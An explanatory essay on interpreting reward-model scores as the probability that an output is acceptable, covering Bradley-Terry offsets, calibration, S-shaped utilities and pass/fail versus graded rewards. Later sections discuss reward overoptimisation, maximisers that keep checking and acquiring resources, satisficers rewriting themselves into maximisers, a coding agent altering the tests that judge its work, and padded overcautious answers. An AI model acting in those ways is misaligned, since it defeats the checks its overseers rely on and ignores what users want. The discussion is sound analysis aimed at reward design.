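# Reading a Reward as the Probability That an Output Is Acceptable

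## Reward scores and what it means to read one as a probability

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a language model's response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to train language models, to pick the best of several candidate responses, and sometimes to decide whether a response should reach a user. The number usually has no fixed scale. For the same request, a response that scores 3 ranks above one that scores 2, but neither is necessarily good enough, and both may be bad.

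One way to give a reward score a fixed meaning is to read it as the probability that the response meets an absolute standard of quality or safety. A reward of 0.9 then means that about nine in ten responses with that score are acceptable, whatever the request was. Because of how developers train reward models, ordinary reward scores don't have this property, and rescaling them doesn't provide it unless someone also decides where to set the standard.

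Suppose a customer tells a company's support assistant that the company charged her twice for March and asks for a refund. Answer A confirms the duplicate charge and says the refund will take five working days. Answer B apologises warmly and sends her to the help pages. Answer C promises the refund and a free month that the company does not offer. The company has to decide which answers are fit to send.

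### From comparisons to scores

The language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over responses y, given a prompt x, so if many customers send the same message, answers A, B and C turn up with different frequencies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to improve a policy. Developers first train it to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the policy to produce responses with higher scores.

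The preferences are mostly comparisons. A rater sees answers A and B side by side and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks an item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the judge picks A three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of an unbounded raw score r gives the form in common use:

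P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x,A) − r(x,B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, 1 to about 0.73, 2 to 0.88 and 4.6 to 0.99. Its inverse, the *logit*, log(p/(1−p)), turns a probability back into log-odds. It maps 0.9 to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. Near the top of the scale, a large increase in score therefore raises the probability only slightly.

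The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

### What the comparisons leave open

That formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C the raw scores 2, 1 and 0. Adding 7 to all three changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. The constant can also differ for each prompt, so we could add 7 for the refund question and subtract 4 for a question about passwords. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. The trained network still outputs a definite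 number for each answer, but the raters' choices contain no information about the zero point for each prompt, the *prompt offset*, which comes from accidents of initialisation and generalisation.

So a score of 2 on the refund question and a 2 on the password question don't necessarily indicate equally good answers. Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within one prompt. Even then, adding the same constant to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so they could not determine the score at which an answer becomes acceptable.

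A Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an answer wins a particular comparison, so applying the sigmoid to a raw score, with no opponent, does not give a meaningful probability. For answer A the result is σ(2) = 0.88, but shifting the refund prompt's scores by −4, which the comparisons permit, changes it to σ(−2) = 0.12. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) warn against this step for the same reason in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Lambert writes loosely that reward models output a probability of an input being "of high quality", but then correctly explains this as the probability of being the chosen answer in a pair.

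A reward model can also be trained on single answers that raters label as fit or unfit to send. With the usual loss for yes/no prediction, its scores have no free offset, because adding a constant to them would change the model's predictions and worsen its fit. The sigmoid of a score therefore estimates the probability of a "fit" label. The outcome reward models that Lambert describes are trained this way, on solutions marked correct or incorrect.

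According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), Bradley-Terry models remain the default among reward models that output one number, but several leading laboratories now use language models that write out a judgement. DeepSeek trained its V4 model with a judge that follows a rubric. The judge for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which again gives an order but no threshold for acceptability. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no calibration results for the judges' scores in these laboratories' reports.

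### What training does with the scores

In the final step developers look for a policy π that earns high reward without moving far from the starting policy π₀:

maximise  E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is reasonably accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

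π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward / penalty strength). In practice, training only approximates this policy.

Suppose the support assistant starts out giving answer A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 47%, B 43% and C 10%. Halving β changes these figures to 73%, 25% and 2%. Adding 7 to every score leaves the policy unchanged, because each weight and Z(x) grow by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Standard training never depended on the prompt offset, which helps explain why developers could leave it undetermined for so long.

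For sampling several answers and keeping the top one, Sun and colleagues are right that a reward model need only put responses in the right order and need not predict preference probabilities accurately. Under a KL penalty, the spacing between scores matters too. Raising B's score from 1 to 1.9 leaves the order unchanged, but the optimal policy at β = 1 then gives B 65% and A only 29%. Stretching or squeezing the scale therefore changes what the policy will do. If the transformation is nonlinear, as the sigmoid is, the prompt offset no longer cancels, so it has to be set before the transformation is applied.

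High scores call for particular caution, because a reward model errs in both directions and selecting for high scores also selects for upward errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller models on its labels. As optimisation against a small model's score increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The simplest account treats the score as true quality plus independent noise, so picking the highest score partly means picking the largest upward error. As the paper points out, if the noise is well-behaved, this account predicts disappointing gains but no decline, so the errors among high scores must be worse than it assumes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system keeps the best of 64 candidates, about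 half of the selection weight falls on the top 1% of scores, where a defect can affect the selection while hardly changing any average. On real candidate pools, however, the study found such failures only rarely and only in code generation, so a decline in quality is far from inevitable.

### The proposal, and the accuracy it requires

Wang and colleagues treat each response as either good or not good for its prompt. Training should then move the policy towards the responses it would give if only the good ones were kept. The reward depends on the response through the *acceptance probability* p(x,y), the probability that response y is good for prompt x. A value of 0.9 means the same on the refund question as on the password question.

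An absolute number also supports decisions that a ranking cannot. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) lists what a deployed system may do with a candidate response: show it, refuse, generate another, or pass the case to a person. If the assistant drafts four answers to the customer, a ranking identifies the best one but does not indicate whether it is fit to send.

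All this assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are acceptable. Suppose the company's staff check 500 answers with scores near 0.8. If 400 are acceptable, the scorer is calibrated at that level. If only 300 are, it is overconfident, and a rule that sends everything above 0.8 will let through about twice as many bad answers with scores near 0.8 as the company expected.

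Calibration and good ranking are separate properties, and a scorer can have either without the other. If 70% of all answers are fit to send, a scorer that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between A and C. Conversely, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a score equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so picking the top-scoring candidate does no systematic harm. The amount and type of calibration a system needs therefore depend on how its scores are used.

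### Three events that "acceptable" may name

A probability is always the probability of some event, and "the response is acceptable" can name at least three.

"Acceptable" may mean that the response meets a written standard. Gans uses this sense when he defines an acceptable completion as one that is acceptable under the deployment policy, meaning the operator's rules. The support company might require correct refund terms and forbid promises it cannot keep. Answer C would then fail, however much customers liked it. If the standard is clear enough to settle every case, the only uncertainty is the scorer's. Someone with the billing record and the refund terms could check whether an answer is acceptable, and a perfect scorer would output only 0 or 1.

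It may mean instead that the response beats a *reference response*, a particular answer whose raw score serves as the bar for that prompt. This is the definition Wang and colleagues adopt for rewards that come from comparisons, and it solves the offset problem neatly. The acceptance probability is

p(x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) )

and since both scores belong to the same prompt, the offset drops out. For harmlessness, their example of a reference is a canned reply such as "I am unable to answer that question". No new labels are necessary, provided that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well. The price is that the bar is only as good as the reference. If the reference answer also promises a free month, a more polite version of the same false promise may beat it with probability 0.9 and still be unfit to send.

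A reward may also be read as the probability that a randomly chosen rater would accept the response. *SanSi*, a model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option, is trained on this kind of target. For crowd-labelled items, *SanSi* (2026) sets the target for each option to the share of annotators who chose it. If 70 of 100 raters would send answer B, its acceptance probability is 0.7, and a perfect scorer would output 0.7. Disagreement among raters is part of what this number measures, so looking things up will not remove it. The number also depends on who the raters are, since customers and compliance staff may accept quite different answers.

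These probabilities can differ widely for the same response and all be correct. Suppose answer D reads, in full, "Refund issued, five working days." If that is true, D almost certainly meets the written standard. It might win one in five comparisons against the fuller, friendlier answer A, and perhaps 65% of raters would accept it.

Comparison data add another ambiguity, because the Bradley-Terry formula can give the same probability for different reasons. Sun and colleagues assume that raters misjudge a pair more often when the two responses are close in quality. On that assumption, a response with a 0.6 chance of beating the reference could be better by a margin that raters often miss. The 0.6 could also reflect a lasting difference in taste, with 60% of raters preferring the response.

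A calibration test must use labels for the same event as the score. Suppose the assistant's answers beat a mediocre reference 90% of the time, the scorer correctly outputs 0.9, and compliance staff then find that 60% of those answers meet the refund policy. The scorer will look badly overconfident, although its probabilities are accurate for the comparison. Recalibrating it against the staff's labels would change what the score refers to, from beating the reference to meeting the policy.

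## Why the probability of clearing a bar makes an S-shaped utility

A company that rewards its support assistant with the acceptance probability also sets how much each improvement in an answer is worth, perhaps without meaning to. The reward rises a lot when a poor answer becomes passable, but hardly at all when an excellent answer becomes superb. Decision theory explains why. People who choose by their chance of reaching a target behave exactly as if they were maximising an expected utility, and their beliefs about the target determine the utility function.

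### A chance of success is an expected utility

Expected utility is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Each outcome has a number, its utility, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility over the outcomes it may lead to. Let Q be the quality of the answer the assistant is about to give, and T the bar. Both may be uncertain. The assistant might produce answer A or answer C, and the company may not know how full an explanation its customers expect. The chance that the answer clears the bar is

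P(Q ≥ T) = Σ P(Q = q) · P(T ≤ q | Q = q)

= Σ P(Q = q) · U(q) = E[ U(Q) ],  where U(q) = P(T ≤ q)

The sums run over the possible qualities q. The step from the first line to the second assumes that the bar is independent of the quality, so knowing how good the answer is doesn't help us predict where the bar lies. U is the bar's *distribution function*, which means U(q) is the probability that the bar is no higher than q. Maximising the chance of success is therefore the same as maximising the expected value of U.

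Conversely, any bounded utility that rises with quality can be read as the probability of clearing some bar, given a mild continuity condition. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choices, so we can rescale the utility to run from 0 to 1, and it is then the distribution function of that bar. A utility that grows without limit, such as an unbounded raw score, can't be an acceptance probability even after rescaling, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

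Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, trace the equation to the insurance economist Karl Borch, who observed in 1968 that ranking insurance prospects by their chance of survival amounts to maximising an expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, worked out the equivalence for lotteries with known probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended it to the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, under which people supply their own probabilities. An observer could not tell from the choices of someone who follows these axioms whether that person was maximising a utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

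One standard way to measure the utility of an outcome is to offer a person a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The utility is the chance of winning at which the person is indifferent. It has the form of a probability, but there is no event that it is the probability of. Bordley and LiCalzi read it as the probability that the outcome meets the target, while Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results. For a person's preferences, the choice between these readings may be mostly one of convenience. It matters for a reward model because staff can check whether an answer is fit to send, and a scorer can be wrong about how often that happens.

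### How the bar shapes the curve

Castagnoli and Li Calzi also point out that, on this reading, the utility gained by moving from quality 5 to quality 6 is the probability that the bar lies between 5 and 6. An improvement therefore adds utility only if the bar might lie between the old quality and the new one.

The utility U is S-shaped if the bar has a single most likely position and other positions become less likely the further they are from it. As quality rises toward the most likely position, each step crosses likelier positions for the bar than the last, so the curve steepens. Past that position, each step crosses less likely ones, so the curve flattens. The slope of U is the bar's probability density, so a single-peaked density makes U convex below the peak and concave above it. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, used this argument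 to explain Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people tend to take risks to avoid losses and to avoid risks when they stand to gain. In LiCalzi's account, the point that separates losses from gains is the person's most likely target.

Other beliefs about the bar give other curves. Bordley and colleagues work through the normal, uniform and exponential cases below.

| Belief about the bar | Utility of quality q | Even-odds gambles, against their average for certain |
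|---|---|---|
| Exactly t | Step: 0 below t, 1 from t upwards | Only the chance of reaching t counts |
| Logistic, centre m, scale s | Sigmoid: σ((q − m)/s) | Better if centred below m, worse if centred above |
| Normal, centre m | A very similar S-curve | The same |
| Equally likely anywhere from a to b | Straight line from 0 to 1 | Equally good, within that range |
| Exponential: lowest positions likeliest | 1 − e^(−λq), concave throughout | Worse |

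The logistic row covers the previous section's reference response, because σ(r − r_ref) is the distribution function of a logistic bar centred on the reference's raw score, with a scale of 1. The utility is S-shaped as long as the bar's density has a single peak.

The curve can lose its single S shape when people's standards fall into two groups. If half the people who judge refund answers would accept quality 2 and the other half insist on quality 8, the bar has two likely positions, so the curve climbs steeply near 2, flattens around 5 and climbs again near 8. A sigmoid fitted to their pooled verdicts would overstate the gain from moving from 4 to 6 and understate the gain from moving from 7 to 9. Skewed standards also change the curve's shape. If most customers want a modest answer but a few want far more, the bar has a long upper tail, and improvements above its most likely position lose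 their value more slowly.

The S-shape also depends on the scale used to measure quality. If we cube both the answer's quality and the bar, the answer clears the bar in exactly the same cases, so the probability of success is unchanged, but the curve plotted against the new scale has a different shape. The claim that gains far above the bar count for little is therefore meaningful only if something other than acceptance fixes the units of quality, such as raw scores or the number of correct steps in a solution.

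### Gambles on either side of the bar

If the bar follows a logistic distribution centred on quality 5 with scale 1, the probability that an output clears it is 0.05 at quality 2, 0.27 at quality 4, 0.73 at quality 6 and 0.95 at quality 8.

Suppose the assistant can give a safe answer of quality 4, or try a more ambitious one that is equally likely to have quality 2 or 6. Both options have an average quality of 4, but the safe answer clears the bar 27% of the time, while the ambitious one clears it 39% of the time, the average of 5% and 73%. The gamble is better for the same reason that guessing helps a model graded pass/fail. Above the bar, the preference reverses. An answer certain to have quality 6 succeeds 73% of the time, while one equally likely to have quality 4 or 8 succeeds only 61% of the time.

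These preferences are weaker when less is known about the bar. If its scale is 3 instead of 1, the low gamble wins by just 0.43 to 0.42, and the certain 6 beats the high gamble by 0.58 to 0.57. An uncertain bar makes the curve nearly straight over this range, so the reward behaves much like average quality. Bordley and LiCalzi similarly argue that because people usually know less about their future targets than their present ones, their utility for the future should be flatter.

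At the other extreme, the company knows that the bar is exactly 5. The low gamble, between 2 and 6, now succeeds half the time and the certain 4 never does, which strengthens the earlier preference for the gamble. But a near miss now scores no better than a bad one, so a certain 4.9 scores 0 and also loses to the gamble's 0.5. With the logistic bar of scale 1, the certain 4.9 wins by 0.48 to 0.39. Abbas and Matheson find the same problem in companies that give managers fixed targets, where a manager who maximises the chance of hitting the target often makes choices that do not maximise the owner's expected utility. They show that a suitably chosen fixed target can remove the conflict, but it has to be reset whenever the available options change.

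If every available answer misses a known bar, they all score 0, so the score gives no guidance for choosing among them. Borch described the same problem in *Economic Objectives and Decision Problems* (1968) for decision makers who minimise the probability of ruin. When ruin is certain whatever they do, he proposed maximising the expected time until it happens instead.

Bounding the reward matters most for long shots. An answer with a 1% chance of quality 1,000 and a 99% chance of quality 0 has an average quality of 10, so it easily beats an answer guaranteed to have quality 6 if the reward is quality itself. If the reward is the probability of acceptance, the long shot gets about 0.02 and the guaranteed answer gets 0.73. For the same reason, a scorer that mistakes quality 8 for quality 20 inflates the reward by less than 0.05. Bounding the reward gives much less protection near the bar, where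 mistaking quality 3 for quality 8 raises the reward from 0.12 to 0.95.

The reward flattens only as a function of quality. It is linear in the acceptance probability p, because p is itself the utility. Moving from quality 8 to 9 raises p by only 0.03, but that 0.03 is worth as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.53. An assistant whose answers all have a p of 0.5 does as well as one whose answers alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, because both give an acceptable answer half the time on average. Averaging p over a policy's responses therefore gives its expected acceptance rate, provided the probabilities are accurate. A developer who applies another S-shaped function to p to discourage extremes is no longer maximising the acceptance rate. Taking the logarithm of p also changes the objective, though developers may have good reasons to do so in training.

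### When the bar moves with the quality

The step from the first line of the derivation to the second assumes independence. Bordley and LiCalzi give an investment example in which this assumption fails. A nominal return of 6% may meet an investor's needs when inflation is low and fall short when it is high. If one portfolio earns its 6% in low inflation and another earns it in high inflation, no single number can be the utility of a 6% return.

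The support assistant has a similar problem. Suppose customers with simple billing questions expect a lot, with a bar centred on 7, and customers with tangled disputes are grateful for anything sensible, with a bar centred on 3. Each kind makes up half the questions, and both bars have a scale of 1. One version of the assistant gives quality 8 on simple questions and 4 on disputes, and another does the reverse. Both produce the same mix of 4s and 8s, so a single utility curve averaged over the two bars scores both at 0.63. But the first version clears the bar 73% of the time and the second 52%.

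The chance of success is still well defined here, but it no longer reduces to a single curve in quality. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) show in *Benchmarking real-valued acts* that, under mild technical conditions, ranking options by their chance of beating an independent benchmark is equivalent to ordinary expected utility. If the benchmark may depend on the options, it is equivalent to a more general theory in which utility varies with the state of the world.

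If the bar varies by state, we can give each state its own bar and average the results, as we do when the acceptance probability p(x,y) depends on the prompt x. Or we can change the units so that the bar no longer depends on the state, as investors do when they subtract inflation to compare real returns. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each raw score is such a change of units, but it removes the dependence only if the reference is equally demanding across prompts.

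Some dependence of the bar on the answer is harmless. A rater may raise the bar after reading an impressive answer and lower it after reading a weak one. Bordley and LiCalzi show that the verdict does not change if the adjusted bar lies part of the way from the original bar to the answer. If the original bar is 5 and the rater moves it halfway, an answer of quality 7 raises the bar to 6 and still clears it, while an answer of quality 3 lowers the bar to 4 and still fails.

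### Why a bounded reward does not make an agent stop

Maximising the chance of meeting a target differs from *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s as setting a target and taking the first option that meets it. Bordley and LiCalzi explicitly keep the optimising principle and change only what is optimised. A system that maximises its probability of acceptance therefore has reason to keep improving an output that is already likely to be good enough, because it still gains by raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999.

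*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the point with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose one task is to fill a cauldron. A full cauldron scores 1 and extra water earns nothing. But if the broom maximises its expected score and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it still has a reason to spend any spare resources on the remaining 0.1%. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, once it has made them, keeps counting and testing them and acquiring resources for more tests.

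This seems correct to me for agents that maximise expected utility, even when the utility is bounded. The S-shape removes one incentive for extreme behaviour, the hope of enormous quality, but the agent still gains by making it more certain that the output clears the bar.

A natural reply is to restore the stopping rule, letting the agent stop once its *expected* utility reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers such an agent. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong objects that the agent could easily reach its level by turning itself into a maximiser or, in a commenter's variant, by building one. A maximiser does at least as well by the same utility function, and for an agent able to rewrite itself, the change may be simpler than working out a plan.

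BruceyB, a commenter, gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its level only by becoming a maximiser. The satisficer's level is 9 paperclips, and it enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it is offered 9, and gets 10 if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, below its level. A maximiser would refuse, which raises the expected total to 9. The example is contrived, and it works because the agent is still short of its level. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that already meets its level should change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. This shows that the change is permitted, but not that the agent would choose it.

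In the same discussion, an agent content with an *average* of 9 paperclips would accept a tiny chance of making an astronomical number. An agent that maximises the average of a *capped* count, where paperclips beyond 9 add nothing, would refuse that gamble and make nine. The acceptance probability is also capped, so an agent that maximises it would refuse absurd long shots but might check its work obsessively. A satisficer on an uncapped quantity would be open to the long shots but not prone to the obsessive checking.

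I think the better reply concerns the downside of checking. Bostrom's own statement of the case requires that further checking has no relevant downside and that no alternative action has a higher expected utility. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of having gone wrong, each check halves the remaining chance, and each has a downside of 0.01 on the same scale as the reward. The first three checks gain 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The fourth would gain only about 0.006, so the agent stops. If the downside of each check were a hundred times smaller, the agent would stop after nine. Because each check gains half as much as the last, reducing the downside increases the number of checks only modestly. The agent would check endlessly only if checking had no downside or if new doubts kept arising.

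But the agent's own objective has to include a penalty for the time it uses. Soares also objects that the broom's score left out everything else its owner cared about, such as the state of the floor, which a penalty on time does not protect. Notes from a reading group on Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence 12*, suggest short time horizons and goals that need few resources, both of which make large preparations less worthwhile. These help where the task allows them, but they limit the scale of the problem and do not provide a general rule for when to stop.

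### What remains of the objection for single responses

A model that answers a customer once is rewarded with p, the probability that this particular text meets the bar. Unlike the broom, it cannot act again after writing the text, and acquiring resources would not make the text any better, so it can raise p only by writing something else.

The remaining pressure to raise p then affects the prose. If a second apology, another caveat or a restatement of the refund terms lifts p from 0.97 to 0.98, adding it increases the reward. Long, overcautious answers are a nuisance, but a much smaller problem than unlimited resource acquisition, and a company that dislikes them can make brevity part of the bar.

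The KL penalty also reduces the pressure to gain the last few points of probability. With p as the reward, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp(p/β). Since p lies between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, which is about 7 times when β is 0.5. At that setting, the likelihood of a response with p = 0.99 relative to one with p = 0.95 grows by only 8%. At β = 0.01 it grows 55-fold, so a weak penalty restores most of the pressure.

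Satisficing is also simple when software picks among finished drafts. A program can send the first draft with a p of at least 0.95 and stop. If one draft in five qualifies, the program will need five drafts on average, while keeping the best of 64 always requires 64. Armstrong's argument does not apply to this rule, because a fixed loop cannot choose among strategies or rewrite itself.

The objection becomes serious again when the model acts over many steps before anyone judges the result. A coding agent can run more tests, use more computing time, or alter the tests that decide whether its work passes, and each of these may raise the measured probability of success. For such tasks, the bar has to cover both the final product and how the agent did the work, including the resources it used and what it left untouched.

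Even then, the shape of the reward does not determine what a trained agent will pursue. Soares compares this to natural selection, which optimised strictly for reproduction but produced people who value love, beauty and good food, and who use contraception. Training on an acceptance probability might likewise produce an agent with no interest in re-counting its paperclips, or one with unbounded goals.

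## Deciding whether the task has a bar

An acceptance probability is a sensible reward only if the task has a point at which an output is good enough. The support company has such a point because it either sends a drafted answer or holds it back, but a novelist comparing drafts of a chapter may not. Before building the reward, a developer can check whether somebody will accept or reject each output, whether raters' grades cluster at both ends of the scale, and whether an output is worth much more if it is better than good enough.

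### Three tests

A task has a bar, meaning an accept-or-reject decision, if the recipient throws away a response that narrowly misses. If the recipient uses it anyway and is only slightly less satisfied, there is no bar at that point. Many workflows also allow repair. An editor who can fix a near miss in five minutes values it nearly as much as a pass, but a single accept-or-reject line gives it no value.

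Seeing how grades cluster requires a small pilot on a graded scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask the kind of question a good peer reviewer asks about a research paper. Their annotators first rated questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper's content. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s, so the team switched to yes/no labels. The switch lost little information because so few ratings were in the middle. However, the annotators were *IntelliAsk*'s own authors, and a more varied group might have used the middle of the scale more.

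Published ratings often come with only a mean and a standard deviation, but these allow a rough check. Ratings spread evenly over a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of 1.41, and a larger one means that more of the ratings fall near the ends. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026), a clinician rated a model's answers to 56 questions about the heart. The standard deviation was 1.65 for context awareness, which includes asking for missing clinical details, and 1.16 for clinical correctness. The clinician apparently treated context awareness as almost yes/no and correctness as a matter of degree.

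Clustering at both ends means yes/no labels would lose little information on responses like those sampled, but it doesn't prove that the task has a bar. The sample may have contained only very good and very bad responses, and a later policy may produce many more middling ones.

Asking people directly whether value stops rising past the bar is harder. Most people shown two acceptable responses will prefer the better one, because they give up nothing by choosing it. It is more revealing to use the lottery from the previous section and ask what risk of outright failure they would take to exchange a barely acceptable response for an excellent one. If they are indifferent at a 2% risk, the barely acceptable response is worth 0.98 of an excellent one, and a single bar captures nearly all the value. If they are indifferent at a 30% risk, it is worth 0.7, and a reward that treats the two responses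 as equal ignores almost a third of what users want.

### A proof, a code change, a medical answer and an essay

A proof passes all three tests. A referee or a proof-checking program either accepts it or doesn't, and an argument with one unrepaired gap does not establish its theorem. Readers value a short or illuminating proof, but hardly anyone would accept a 30% risk of error to get one. A failed proof may contain a correct and useful lemma, but the proof of that lemma is a separate proof with its own bar.

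A project's maintainer decides whether to merge a code change, reject it or ask for revisions. Clear code has some value beyond getting the change merged, because other people will have to maintain it, but this usually matters less than the absence of bugs. So a single bar fits fairly well, provided the bar is whether the maintainer would merge the change. Automatic tests are a proxy for that decision. A change can pass every test and still duplicate a function the project already has, so a calibrated probability of passing the tests can overstate the chance of a merge.

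A medical answer needs more than one bar. The clinician in Ahmadi and colleagues' study found 34 of the 56 answers acceptable and another nine acceptable with minor issues, but also judged that eight of the 56 could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. Safety should therefore be a separate requirement from general quality, because adding up points for both can hide a failure that should rule the answer out. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) illustrates this danger with pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a fabrication. When the model Qwen3-14B graded pairs of medium difficulty against a generic list of criteria, it scored the correct answer higher in 55% of pairs, the two equally in 23%, and the fabrication higher in 22%.

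An essay has a bar if an examiner must pass or fail it. An essay meant to inform or please readers probably doesn't, because further improvements still make it more valuable. Long texts can also differ in quality in several ways. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write research reports, suggests that differences in coverage, organisation and use of evidence made it hard to obtain reliable preferences between reports. A graded reward suits such writing better than a single bar, although the developer may still want minimum standards, such as answering the question and avoiding plagiarism.

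### Two losses that are easy to confuse

Critics of pass/fail rewards often conflate two complaints. The first is that the reward ignores uncertainty, so an answer with a 60% chance of being acceptable scores the same as one that is certainly acceptable. The second is that it ignores differences in quality among passing answers and among failing ones. Using the probability of acceptance as the reward fixes only the first problem.

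The table compares three rewards on the refund question. The pass/fail reward here rounds the probability to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of 0.5, and the graded reward is the answer's average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The two uncertain answers are adequate if the billing record is right and worthless if it is wrong.

| Answer | Pass/fail reward | Acceptance probability | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
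| Excellent, certainly acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Adequate, certainly acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Adequate if the record is right (60% likely) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Adequate if the record is right (40% likely) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Near miss, certainly unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hopeless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the graded reward separates an excellent answer from an adequate one. But it also gives a higher reward to an answer that is certain to be a near miss than to one with a 60% chance of being fit to send. A company that can't send near misses needs the opposite ranking.

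A reward of 0 or 1 does not always round off uncertainty. If the company asks one randomly chosen rater about each answer, and 60% of raters would accept it, the verdicts are 1s and 0s that average 0.6 over many answers of that kind. Training on these verdicts is noisier than training on the probability, but the expected reward is the same. Always rounding a judge's 0.6 up to 1, by contrast, permanently discards the judge's uncertainty. When a program can check the result exactly, as with unit tests for code, there is no uncertainty about whether the tests pass, so any loss comes from levelling.

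### Does partial credit help?

Programming is a good place to study levelling, because a program that fails overall may still pass most of its tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models on 3,521 problems with each of two rewards. The first was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the second was the share of tests it passed. Their training methods sample 16 programs for each problem and reinforce those that score above the rest of the group. If all 16 score the same, the problem contributes nothing to training, so an all-or-nothing reward ought to work poorly on hard problems, where every program may fail.

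Giving partial credit, by rewarding the pass rate instead of pass/fail, made little difference in four comparisons covering three models and two training methods. It changed the share of 403 held-out problems solved at the first attempt by between +0.3 and −2.2 percentage points. With 16 attempts per problem, the pass/fail reward was ahead in all four comparisons, by about 2 points. In the main comparison, the pass rate sped up progress early in training, but the advantage faded. Using it for the first third of training and then switching to pass/fail gave no clear benefit either.

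The pass rate did supply the missing variety in scores. In groups whose scores differed, 47% of programs received an intermediate score. But Li and colleagues argue that these scores poorly reflected how close a program was to being correct. A brute-force program can pass many tests without being near a full solution, while a program with one small mistake may fail most of them. Rewarding factual answers by word overlap has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) defines this reward as an option alongside exact match. If the correct answer is "12 March 1978", the wrong answer "12 March 1987" still earns 0.67 because it shares two of the three words.

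Another way to measure progress is by how much each step changes the chance of eventually passing. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) applied this to models that answer questions using search and calculation. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A second component, the critic, learned from finished attempts to estimate the probability of success at each point where the model called a tool or processed the result. A step's credit was the change in that probability. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.7 after a good search, and falls to 0.5 when the model extracts the wrong passage, but the final answer is correct. The three steps then receive +0.4, −0.2 and +0.5, which add up to 0.7, the difference between the outcome of 1 and the starting estimate.

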